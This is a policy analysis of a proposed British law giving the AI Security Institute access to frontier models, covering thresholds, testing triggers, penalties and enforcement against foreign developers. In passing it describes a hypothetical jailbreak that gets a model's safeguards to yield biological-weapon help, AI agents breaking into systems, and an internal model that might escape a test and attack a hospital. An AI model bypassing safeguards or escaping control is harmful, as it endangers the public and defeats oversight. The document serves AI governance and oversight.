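Parliament could define the developers it wants to cover in four ways, each of which would miss someone.

| Test | Main advantage | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The developer knows the figure early | A dangerous model that needed less computing |
| Capability | It measures the danger itself | A model that nobody has tested properly |
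| Revenue | It is easy to check and spares start-ups | A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale |
| Availability in Britain | It gives a clear link to the country | Models used only internally or sold only abroad |

The Tony Blair Institute proposes that the law cover only well-resourced developers at first. This answers much of the objection that regulation protects large companies from small competitors, because a university team would not have to hire compliance lawyers. The exemption should have limits, though, because a small company could take a powerful open-weight model and train it further on dangerous material at little cost.

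ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. These are a better way to describe capability than the draft's definition of superintelligence, because AISI can already measure some of them. Nobody could safely establish whether a system can overpower the British state, so a law that depended on that definition would be hard to apply before it was too late.

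The most workable rule would combine the tests. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing would have to notify the regulator. The regulator could also designate a model below that level if it had evidence of a dangerous ability in a listed field. Small developers would be exempt unless the regulator designated one of their models. Ministers could revise the computing threshold as training methods improved, without a new Act of Parliament.

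### What should trigger access?

A law that applied only from a model's release, the obvious trigger, would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which did most to create demand for such a law.

Updates cause a different problem because, as Ludlam and colleagues point out, developers keep changing AI products and never reach a final version. Testing every update would overload AISI and annoy developers for little benefit. But if only the first release were tested, a developer could launch a weak model and improve it later. The business and trade committee sensibly proposes requiring a new assessment after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use.

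A law could attach a different duty to each event.

- **Internal use.** When a covered model first works for the company's staff without human approval of each step, the developer notifies the regulator and sends a summary of its safety tests. The regulator decides whether to order more.
- **First release.** The developer gives AISI access before any outside customer can use the model.
- **Material change.** The developer reports the change, and AISI repeats only the tests that it might affect.
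- **Serious incident.** The developer preserves the version involved and lets AISI examine it.

Developers would still be the first to decide whether a change was material. The regulator would therefore need the power to ask about any update, and to penalise a company that deliberately failed to report a material one.

### How much detail belongs in the Act?

The Tony Blair Institute argues that Parliament should leave most technical details, including thresholds and the form of model access, to expert bodies. It is right about details such as how many tests AISI can run at once, because a number set in an Act might be obsolete by the time the law took effect.

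An Act that promised only "appropriate access" would lead to the same arguments as a vague contract. A future minister could also reduce the duty to almost nothing without a proper debate. Parliament should therefore set the minimum access in the Act itself: a version of the model without safeguards, the developer's own test reports, and enough time and computing capacity to test the model. Ministers could set the numbers in regulations, perhaps starting with 30 working days' notice of a release and 20 working days of testing. The regulator could ask for less for a minor update.

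ControlAI's draft contains a useful check on ministers. Before setting precautions for developers, a minister would have to give Parliament a statement of the threats the precautions address, the evidence that they would work, and the reasons for believing they go no further than necessary. The minister would have to review that statement at least every six months. The same procedure would suit rules on access. If AISI wanted to examine model weights routinely, for example, ministers would have to explain publicly why more limited access was not enough.

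Accepting other countries' tests could reduce the burden on developers. Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models, with a new regulator to enforce the rules. An Australian parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training models abroad could meet these requirements through the international network of AI institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A British law could likewise let AISI accept a test by a trusted counterpart, as long as AISI received the full results and could ask for more.

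### Should AISI become a regulator?

The Tony Blair Institute wants Parliament to establish AISI in law as an independent technical body, without making it a regulator. It argues that regulatory power would damage AISI's position as a trusted expert and its working relationship with industry. It compares AISI to the US standards agency NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which have influence because people respect their expertise.

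According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, the people who collaborated on this paper included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta. Their companies have an obvious interest in a tester without legal powers. But several academics also wrote or contributed to the paper, and its point about trust is plausible whoever makes it. OpenAI's engineers have met AISI every week and shown it internal policies, and they might bring lawyers to those meetings if AISI could fine the company.

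The paper also dates from September 2024, when the institute thought frontier models posed limited cyber and biological risks and did not yet justify restrictive rules. Since then, AI agents have broken into several organisations' systems. Even in 2024 the institute accepted that a new regulator might eventually be needed, and that ministers might hold some powers in the meantime.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a dedicated regulator to address AISI's lack of power, so the two institutes disagree less than they first seem to. The regulator could order a developer to provide access, AISI could run the tests, and the regulator could then decide how to respond to the results. The business and trade committee recommends a similar division.

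This would give the Ada Lovelace Institute most of what it wants but only partly protect the trust the Tony Blair Institute is worried about. If AISI's findings can delay a launch, a developer's engineers will be careful about what they tell AISI, whatever its legal status.

Air accident investigation offers a way to limit the damage. Britain's investigators are separate from the aviation regulator and look for causes instead of blame, and the law restricts the use of what witnesses tell them. The regulator can still ground an unsafe type of aircraft based on their findings. A law on model access could let the regulator use AISI's findings to delay a model or require a repair, but not to fine the developer for the flaw. The regulator could still fine a developer that refused access or lied. Australia's parliamentary committee has proposed a similar limit, under which regulators could not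 base penalties on certain information that companies must report, but could investigate independently.

Developers would still be somewhat less candid, because a delay can cost them more than a fine. That seems acceptable in exchange for being able to act on a dangerous result. AISI already briefs ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, so developers know that its findings may have consequences.

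If the work were divided, the regulator and AISI would also compete for the same few specialists. The regulator would need enough of them to question AISI's conclusions, or AISI would in effect be making the decisions. The human rights committee's single body would avoid this duplication, but Ludlam and colleagues doubt that it could understand every industry that uses AI.

AISI would also need more independence than it has in the Cabinet Office. If its results could stop an American company's launch, a foreign government might threaten tariffs to get a more favourable report. The Tony Blair Institute says the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body, was less effective because it never gained its planned independence. Parliament could protect AISI by giving its director a fixed term and forbidding ministers to direct its findings. Ministers would still set the general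 limits on acceptable risk, as the business and trade committee wants, but they should not decide individual cases.

### One model under two laws

An information-only law would make a developer provide access and answer questions, but let it choose when to launch. A release-conditional law would also make it wait for the regulator's decision before launching. The following example uses an imaginary company, Calder, and an imaginary model, Heron.

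On day 0, Calder finishes Heron, notifies the regulator and gives AISI access. Calder plans to launch Heron in Britain 10 working days later. AISI has 20 working days to test. On day 14, AISI warns Calder that a fairly simple trick gets past Heron's safeguards, so that it gives serious help with a biological weapon. Calder thinks AISI is exaggerating but agrees to fix the flaw, which takes 15 working days. AISI then needs five more to check the fix.

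Under the information-only law, Calder launches Heron on day 10 as planned, four days before AISI's warning. The law does not require Calder to withdraw Heron, so the public can use the flawed version until Calder installs the repair on day 29.

Under the release-conditional law, Calder cannot launch until the regulator decides. AISI finishes checking the repair on day 34, and the regulator approves the release on day 36. If AISI had found nothing, the regulator would have taken the five working days after the test to decide, and Calder could have launched on day 25.

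Suppose each working day of delay costs Calder £500,000 in British sales. AISI's costs are easier to estimate. Dividing its £66 million budget among its more than 100 specialists gives at most about £3,000 per specialist per working day, including computing and overheads. Ten specialists would therefore cost up to £600,000 for the main test and up to £150,000 for the check on the repair.

| | Information-only | Release-conditional |
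|---|---|---|
| Launch of the flawed model | Day 10 | Day 36, after repair |
| Delay | None | 26 working days |
| Calder's lost British sales | None | £13 million |
| Cost of AISI's work | Up to £750,000 | Up to £750,000, plus the regulator's costs |
| Time the public can use the flawed version | 19 working days | None |
| Delay if AISI finds no flaw | None | 15 working days |

The wait prevents nearly four weeks of exposure to a dangerous flaw, but safe models have to wait too. If Calder released ten models and only one had such a flaw, it would lose a total of 161 working days of sales, worth £80.5 million. Customers would also have to make do with older models. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cyber security company, warned after Narayan's October speech against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces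 Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A law that made every model wait three weeks would be a good example of such regulation.

Most of the delay in this example comes from starting the test too late. If Calder gave AISI a nearly finished version 15 working days earlier, a safe model could launch on day 10 as planned. The flawed one would launch on day 21, 11 working days late. Across the ten models, lost sales would fall from £80.5 million to £5.5 million. AISI would have to confirm that the finished model was not much different from the version it had tested, which might add a few days.

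Earlier testing also improves the information-only law. AISI would have warned Calder the day before it finished the model, and a responsible company would probably delay its launch voluntarily. The power to require a delay matters when the company disagrees with AISI or fears losing customers to a competitor.

The case for waiting is strongest if Calder intends to publish Heron's weights, because a repair on day 29 would not reach the copies people had downloaded since day 10.

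A sensible law would use both designs. Every covered developer would have to provide access and information. A release would have to wait only if the developer planned to publish the weights, or if early tests by AISI or the developer suggested a dangerous ability in a listed field. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could launch. Ministers already work to a similar deadline on company takeovers, with 30 working days to decide whether a notified deal needs a full national security assessment. The regulator might need one extension for a difficult case, but it should have to give reasons.

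Neither law would protect people from a flaw that AISI failed to find, or from an attacker in a country where Heron was already on sale.

### How should the law protect secrets?

The law would require developers to hand over their most valuable information, so it should also protect that information. Parliament could make it a crime for AISI's staff, the regulator or an outside tester to disclose a developer's secrets without permission. Such a ban would also exempt the information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

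Deciding who may receive AISI's findings is harder. Under ControlAI's draft, officials could use information from computing suppliers only to carry out the Act or to investigate offences under it. An equally narrow rule for AISI would reassure developers but could be dangerous. If AISI discovered that a model could break into software used by hospitals, it should be able to warn the hospitals' technicians immediately.

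The Tony Blair Institute proposes letting AISI share relevant information with sector regulators and the public for clearly defined purposes, while respecting trade secrets. The Act could name the main recipients, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and limit each to the information it needs. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority might learn that a model is easy to trick into approving fraudulent payments, but not how the developer trained it.

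The law should also protect the government's secrets by forbidding developers from recording AISI's test questions or training on them, and by letting AISI withhold classified questions from its report. It should require AISI to tell the public when a developer has refused access, after a short delay if the model's existence is still confidential.

AISI needs legal duties of its own, because its agents acted against real people on the live internet in July. An independent inspector could check its security each year and after any incident. Developers would then have less reason to say that their models are safer on their own systems.

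### Penalties and appeals

Under ControlAI's draft, an individual who develops or operates a superintelligent system could go to prison for life. A company that does so could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines if the offence continued. The court would also have to order that the model's weights be forfeited and normally destroyed.

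These penalties would be excessive for a company that gave AISI access a week late, but the limit on fines would be reasonable for an outright refusal. A developer with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £2 billion, probably far more than it would earn by launching a model in Britain a month early. The law should set lower limits for late notices and incomplete documents, or developers will have an incentive to argue that they are not covered.

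Lying to testers should be a separate offence. The draft allows up to two years in prison for someone who gives false information or destroys records to conceal the truth. Adopting this for managers who deliberately mislead AISI would be sensible. But the draft would also treat anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as guilty of it unless they could prove a defence, which might frighten junior engineers into silence. The business and trade committee wants protected channels for whistleblowers, which would probably reveal more than the threat of prosecution.

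Such a law would also need a clear exemption for testers, because a carelessly worded ban on improving dangerous abilities could make AISI's fine-tuning tests a crime.

Developers would need a quick way to challenge the regulator. If an appeal automatically suspended an order for access, a company could appeal against every order and launch its model while the case continued. It would be better to let testing go ahead unless a tribunal stopped it. The tribunal might do so if AISI demanded the weights when remote access would be enough, because a later ruling could not undo the disclosure of a secret.

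If a company appeals against a delayed release, the model should stay off the market until the tribunal rules. The tribunal could check whether the regulator acted lawfully, fairly and on reasonable evidence, without running the tests again. For fines, it should be able to reconsider the amount from scratch. If the evidence is classified, a security-cleared lawyer could argue for the company in a closed hearing, as already happens in some national security cases.

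Calder would lose £500,000 for each day it waited for the tribunal, even if it won. Ministers are unlikely to promise compensation, so the Act should set the tribunal a deadline too, perhaps 20 working days.

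## Could Britain enforce access against a foreign company?

Parliament could pass an access law that covers American AI developers, and a regulator could fine their British businesses for breaking it. But neither could force a company to hand over a model it keeps in the United States. If a developer values its British customers, a threat to ban the sale of untested models would probably persuade it to give access, unless the US government had told it not to. The threat would do little to secure access to a model that the company uses only internally.

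Enforcement depends on whether British law applies to the company, whether Britain can punish it, and whether punishment would get AISI access to the model. Disputes over facial recognition, a message board and encrypted backups show that Britain can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

### Does British law apply?

Parliament can make law for companies anywhere, but courts presume that an Act applies only within the UK unless its wording or purpose shows otherwise. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, an American engineering company with no business of its own in Britain, produce documents it held abroad. In 2024 the Court of Appeal let the Competition and Markets Authority demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen, because competition law treats a corporate group as one business. An access law should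 expressly cover overseas developers and define the link with Britain that brings them within it.

Clearview AI's case shows how long a dispute over that link can last. Clearview, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a tool for searching them. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million for using British residents' images, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The ICO also ordered Clearview to delete the images.

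A tribunal overturned Clearview's fine in 2023. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* explains that the tribunal did so because it thought data protection law did not cover work done solely for foreign governments, not because of Clearview's location. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, it held that immunity covers people exercising a state's authority, but not commercial activities.

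The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal in October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. Clearview argued that the law covers only companies that monitor people's behaviour themselves, while the regulator said that collecting and organising the photographs itself counts as monitoring (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Even if the regulator wins, the lower tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law, more than four years after the fine.

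An AI developer could make a similar argument if it supplied its model to an American cloud company, which then sold it to British customers. The Act should therefore cover any developer whose model reaches British customers, whoever sells it to them.

A country can keep jurisdiction over a company that has left its market. In February 2026 a Canadian appeal court upheld privacy findings against Clearview in British Columbia. Feltrin (2026) explains in *Beyond BC* that a company can still have a sufficient link with the province after it stops doing business there.

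### Can Britain punish the company?

4chan, an American message board, has ignored Ofcom, its British regulator. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded a copy of 4chan's assessment of the risks from illegal content, and in October it fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two such demands. In March 2026 it fined 4chan a further £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). When Ofcom asked again for the money in July, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*).

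4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, also sued Ofcom in Washington. A judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as a foreign state body, was immune. But he said Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where the forums could then defend themselves. He said the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*.

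In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), treats these remarks as proof that Ofcom cannot collect its fines in America. The judge did not go that far, but Byrne is probably right about the result, because American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines.

Ofcom's wider record of collecting fines is not much better. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that companies had paid two of the 11 online safety fines issued since March 2025, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. One of the other nine was under appeal and one was not yet overdue. Dawes accepted that Ofcom would never recover some of the money.

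A large AI developer has more to lose in Britain than 4chan, which says it has no operations abroad. A court could freeze the developer's British bank accounts or order its British customers to pay the regulator what they owe the developer. Companies in this position tend to contest regulators' demands in British courts. Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's information notices and lost on 30 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026).

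The judges would overturn Ofcom's view of what information it needed only if that view was irrational. They decided for themselves whether the notices were proportionate, but they wanted evidence of the extra burden, and the companies did not provide enough. A developer that called an AISI test too expensive would probably need to show what the test cost on top of the safety work it already had to do.

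### Would punishment produce the model?

Apple, which has a large British business, responded to a British order by taking a feature away from its customers there. The government had given it a technical capability notice, a usually secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to remain able to hand over users' data. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering British users an optional form of encryption for iCloud backups that even Apple could not unlock. It kept the option everywhere else.

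The US government objected strongly to Britain's demand, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Britain issued a new notice in September, reportedly limited to British users. The judges hearing Apple's case in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) cite a Financial Times report in which British officials said the US government was no longer pressing them to withdraw the new notice. Apple challenged the government again in July 2026.

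On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, a fact the government had refused to admit for almost two years. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful, and expects to hear that argument in the first half of 2027. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature.

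Withdrawal suited British investigators quite well, because Apple holds the keys to ordinary backups and can unlock them in response to a valid legal request. It often suits Ofcom too, because blocking British users keeps British children off a site. Dawes said four of the companies that had not paid their fines had done this. But if an AI developer withdraws a model from Britain, AISI has nothing to test.

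Ofcom has had the same problem with some pornography sites. Late in 2026 it fined four providers a total of £875,000, and all four blocked British users. Two still had not supplied information Ofcom had demanded, so they faced further penalties of £200 a day (Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*). Ofcom fined another site, Fapello, £600,000 for its conduct before it left, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement*.

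| | Does British law apply? | Has Britain punished the company? | Did Britain get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview | Yes, according to the Upper Tribunal, but an appeal is pending | A £7.5 million fine, still in dispute | Apparently not, since Clearview is still fighting the order to delete images |
| 4chan | Ofcom says yes, 4chan says no | £540,000 in fines, with no sign of payment | No |
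| Apple | The tribunal will decide whether the notice was lawful | No public sign of a penalty | Largely, because Apple withdrew the feature |

### Where Britain has leverage

A regulator can serve orders on a foreign company's **British subsidiaries and staff**. This is most useful against Google DeepMind, many of whose researchers work in London. A court could order its British company to give the regulator access to a model that those researchers use every day. Google might reply that its American parent owns the weights. To deal with this, the Act could impose the duty on any company in the group that can provide access in practice, whoever owns the model.

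The London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic would be less useful to a regulator. Their staff could hand over documents and explain how their company works, but head office can cut off their access to its systems in minutes. A regulator should not order an engineer to log in and copy a model against the company's instructions. The engineer would risk dismissal and perhaps prosecution in America, and the company would move sensitive work out of Britain.

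**Sales to British customers** give Britain its strongest leverage, because a regulator can forbid them without help from abroad. Banks and hospitals would obey a ban. Some individuals would get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, but the developer would still lose its large British contracts.

**Cloud companies and app stores** can make a ban effective. Apple and Google could remove an app from their British stores, and cloud companies could stop selling the model to British businesses. Ofcom can already ask a court to order payment, advertising and internet companies to cut off a website. None of these businesses could provide a version without safeguards unless the developer had given them one. If the weights were in a British data centre, a court could perhaps order the cloud company to preserve them, but the developer could avoid this by running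 the model abroad.

**Public contracts** could require developers to allow testing of the models that government departments buy, but a developer that does not want the government's business can refuse these terms.

**Directors' liability** would matter mostly to people who live in Britain or want to visit. Britain could not normally get an American executive extradited for refusing a test, because extradition requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The threat would work best at Google DeepMind, whose leaders live and work in London. At the British sales office of an American company, the law might punish a manager who had no power to provide the model, so managers should have a defence if they did everything they reasonably could.

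### When American law forbids the test

English courts can order a company to comply even when doing so would break a foreign law. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), the Court of Appeal upheld an order to disclose documents even though disclosure would breach Iranian law. It weighed the actual risk of prosecution in Iran against the need for the documents. American judges take a similar approach when foreign companies say that their home country's law forbids disclosure.

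British ministers can hardly call it unreasonable for a government to protect its companies from foreign demands, because the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets them forbid people in Britain from giving commercial documents to foreign authorities. Parliament passed the Act largely in response to American competition cases.

A model access law should probably include a narrow defence for cases where foreign law prohibits access. Without one, a company would face a fine for obeying an export control order that it did not ask for and could not lift. If the defence were too broad, developers could use any informal objection from the US government as a reason to refuse AISI access. The defence could depend on four conditions.

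1. The developer shows the regulator the law or formal order that forbids the test. A request does not count.
2. It applies for any available licence within five working days, and gives the regulator a copy of the application and the reply.
3. It provides everything the foreign law still allows, which might include summaries of its own tests.
4. It keeps the model off the British market while it waits.

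A copy of the application would show whether the developer had made a serious request. A company that wanted to avoid the test could submit a weak application and blame US officials for the refusal. The officials might also leave an application unanswered for months. The regulator could then allow the sale if it received good alternative evidence, such as the full report of a US government test.

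A ban on selling untested models would not have reduced Anthropic's sales any further in June, because the Commerce Department had already cut off its foreign customers. It would have been more effective against the September request, which affected AISI's tests but not Anthropic's sales.

### What would each side lose?

A developer would probably give AISI access if this cost it less than leaving Britain. Its costs include its engineers' time, the risk of a leak and any punishment by the US government. It comes out ahead by cooperating when:

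*C* + *pH* < *L*

Here *C* is the yearly cost of giving access, and *L* is the yearly profit the developer would lose by leaving Britain. *H* is the profit it would lose if the US government punished it for cooperating, and *p* is the yearly chance of such punishment.

A hypothetical developer has worldwide sales of £20 billion, 3% of them in Britain. If it keeps half its sales revenue after running costs, leaving Britain would cost it £300 million a year. If supporting AISI's tests costs £10 million a year and adds a one in 1,000 annual chance of a leak costing £50 billion, the leak risk adds an average of £50 million a year, bringing the total to £60 million. Without American pressure, the developer should easily prefer to cooperate.

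American pressure could change that. The table assumes that US officials respond by making the developer switch off its main models for everyone, and that all its sales come from those models.

| Time offline | Lost profit worldwide | Developer cooperates if the yearly chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as in June | £493 million | 49% |
| Three months | £2.5 billion | 10% |
| One year | £10 billion | 2.4% |

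If only 1% of the developer's sales were British, a 2% chance of being taken offline for three months would make it leave Britain. These figures are invented, but real developers also earn far more outside Britain than in it, so even an unlikely American penalty could outweigh their British profits. An agreement in which the US government promised not to punish developers for cooperating would therefore help AISI more than a larger British fine.

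4chan's calculation is simpler. About 1.4 million of its more than 20 million monthly visitors are British, according to Katten Muchin Rosenman's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*. Even if a court cut them all off, 4chan would keep more than 90% of its audience. It has lost very little by refusing so far.

A ban would also hurt Britain. If another company sold a model that was nearly as good, customers would mainly face the cost and inconvenience of switching. But if the banned model were much better than its rivals at finding software flaws, British banks and hospitals would have to defend themselves without it, while attackers abroad might have it. The threat of a ban is therefore least credible when a model is exceptionally capable, which is also when AISI most needs to test it.

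AISI might also lose goodwill, because a developer that had left Britain would have less reason to send it early versions of models or meet the institute's staff every week.

Ministers could reduce the harm by letting hospitals, banks and other essential services use an untested model under strict conditions. But the developer would then keep some of its best customers and be under less pressure to allow a test. Ministers would also find it hard to refuse the next company an exception after granting one. Before passing the law, they should decide how long they could tolerate being without a leading model, because developers will try to guess the limit.

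### American retaliation

The US government could punish Britain as well as the developer. It has already threatened a 100% tariff over the digital services tax, and Britain exports roughly £60 billion of goods to the United States each year. Losing 1% of those exports would cost British companies £600 million in sales, as much as the imaginary developer sells in Britain. Those losses could fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI, such as carmakers or whisky distillers.

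Congress is also considering action against foreign regulators. According to Byrne, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in Washington and let Americans sue regulators over orders he regards as censorship. Byrne has campaigned against Ofcom and is not neutral. A test for biological weapons risks does not censor anyone, but developers might argue that an order to change a model's answers does.

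The US could also target individuals. US officials have imposed visa bans on the British campaigner Imran Ahmed and four other Europeans, whom they accused of censorship or of treating American technology companies unfairly, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Judge Loretta Preska Dismiss Imran Ahmed Case?* (2026), citing Reuters. A ban on AISI's staff would be a serious problem because the institute has an office in San Francisco.

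Retaliation isn't inevitable. American objections to the Apple notice seem to have faded after Britain limited it to British users. Ministers could not limit an AI test in the same way, because AISI would be testing the same model that Americans use. But Gabbard's main objection was to exposing Americans' private messages, which an AI test would not do. Access orders should also be public where possible. According to Carmichael and colleagues, two members of Congress complained that Britain had let Apple brief the Vice President and the Attorney General about its case, but not Congress.

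A law that applied equally to Google DeepMind, Mistral and DeepSeek would be easier to defend as a safety measure. The US government would still notice that most of the companies affected were American.

### Models that never go on sale

A sales ban puts no pressure on a company that does not plan to sell the model. If an American developer trained a powerful system for its own researchers, it could obey a British ban for years without showing AISI anything. The system might still help build the next model, or escape from a test and attack a British hospital.

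Parliament could put more pressure on a developer by forbidding it to sell any model in Britain unless AISI could also test its internal models. A developer that refused would risk all its British revenue. But British customers might lose a harmless product because of a dispute about a different model, and a court could find this disproportionate. The company would also be protecting its most valuable secret, so it would be more willing to leave the British market.

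The regulator would first have to learn of the model from the company's own report, a whistleblower or a foreign government. A company that wanted to hide the model would leave it out of the report, and Britain could not send inspectors to a data centre in Texas without American permission.

Britain's legal claim would be weaker as well. Clearview was collecting pictures of people in Britain, and 4chan had British users, but a model used only in San Francisco might have no British customers and no effect in Britain until something went wrong. Parliament could base the law on the risk to Britain, but American officials would see this as Britain claiming the right to inspect any laboratory in the world.

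Google DeepMind is the main exception, because its staff could be using an internal model in London. A regulator could order a test, enter the company's offices and question the managers responsible. Google could respond by moving the most sensitive work to California, and Britain would then lose jobs and expertise as well as access. Ministers would have to use their strongest powers carefully, because those powers would most affect the developer that has based the most research in Britain.
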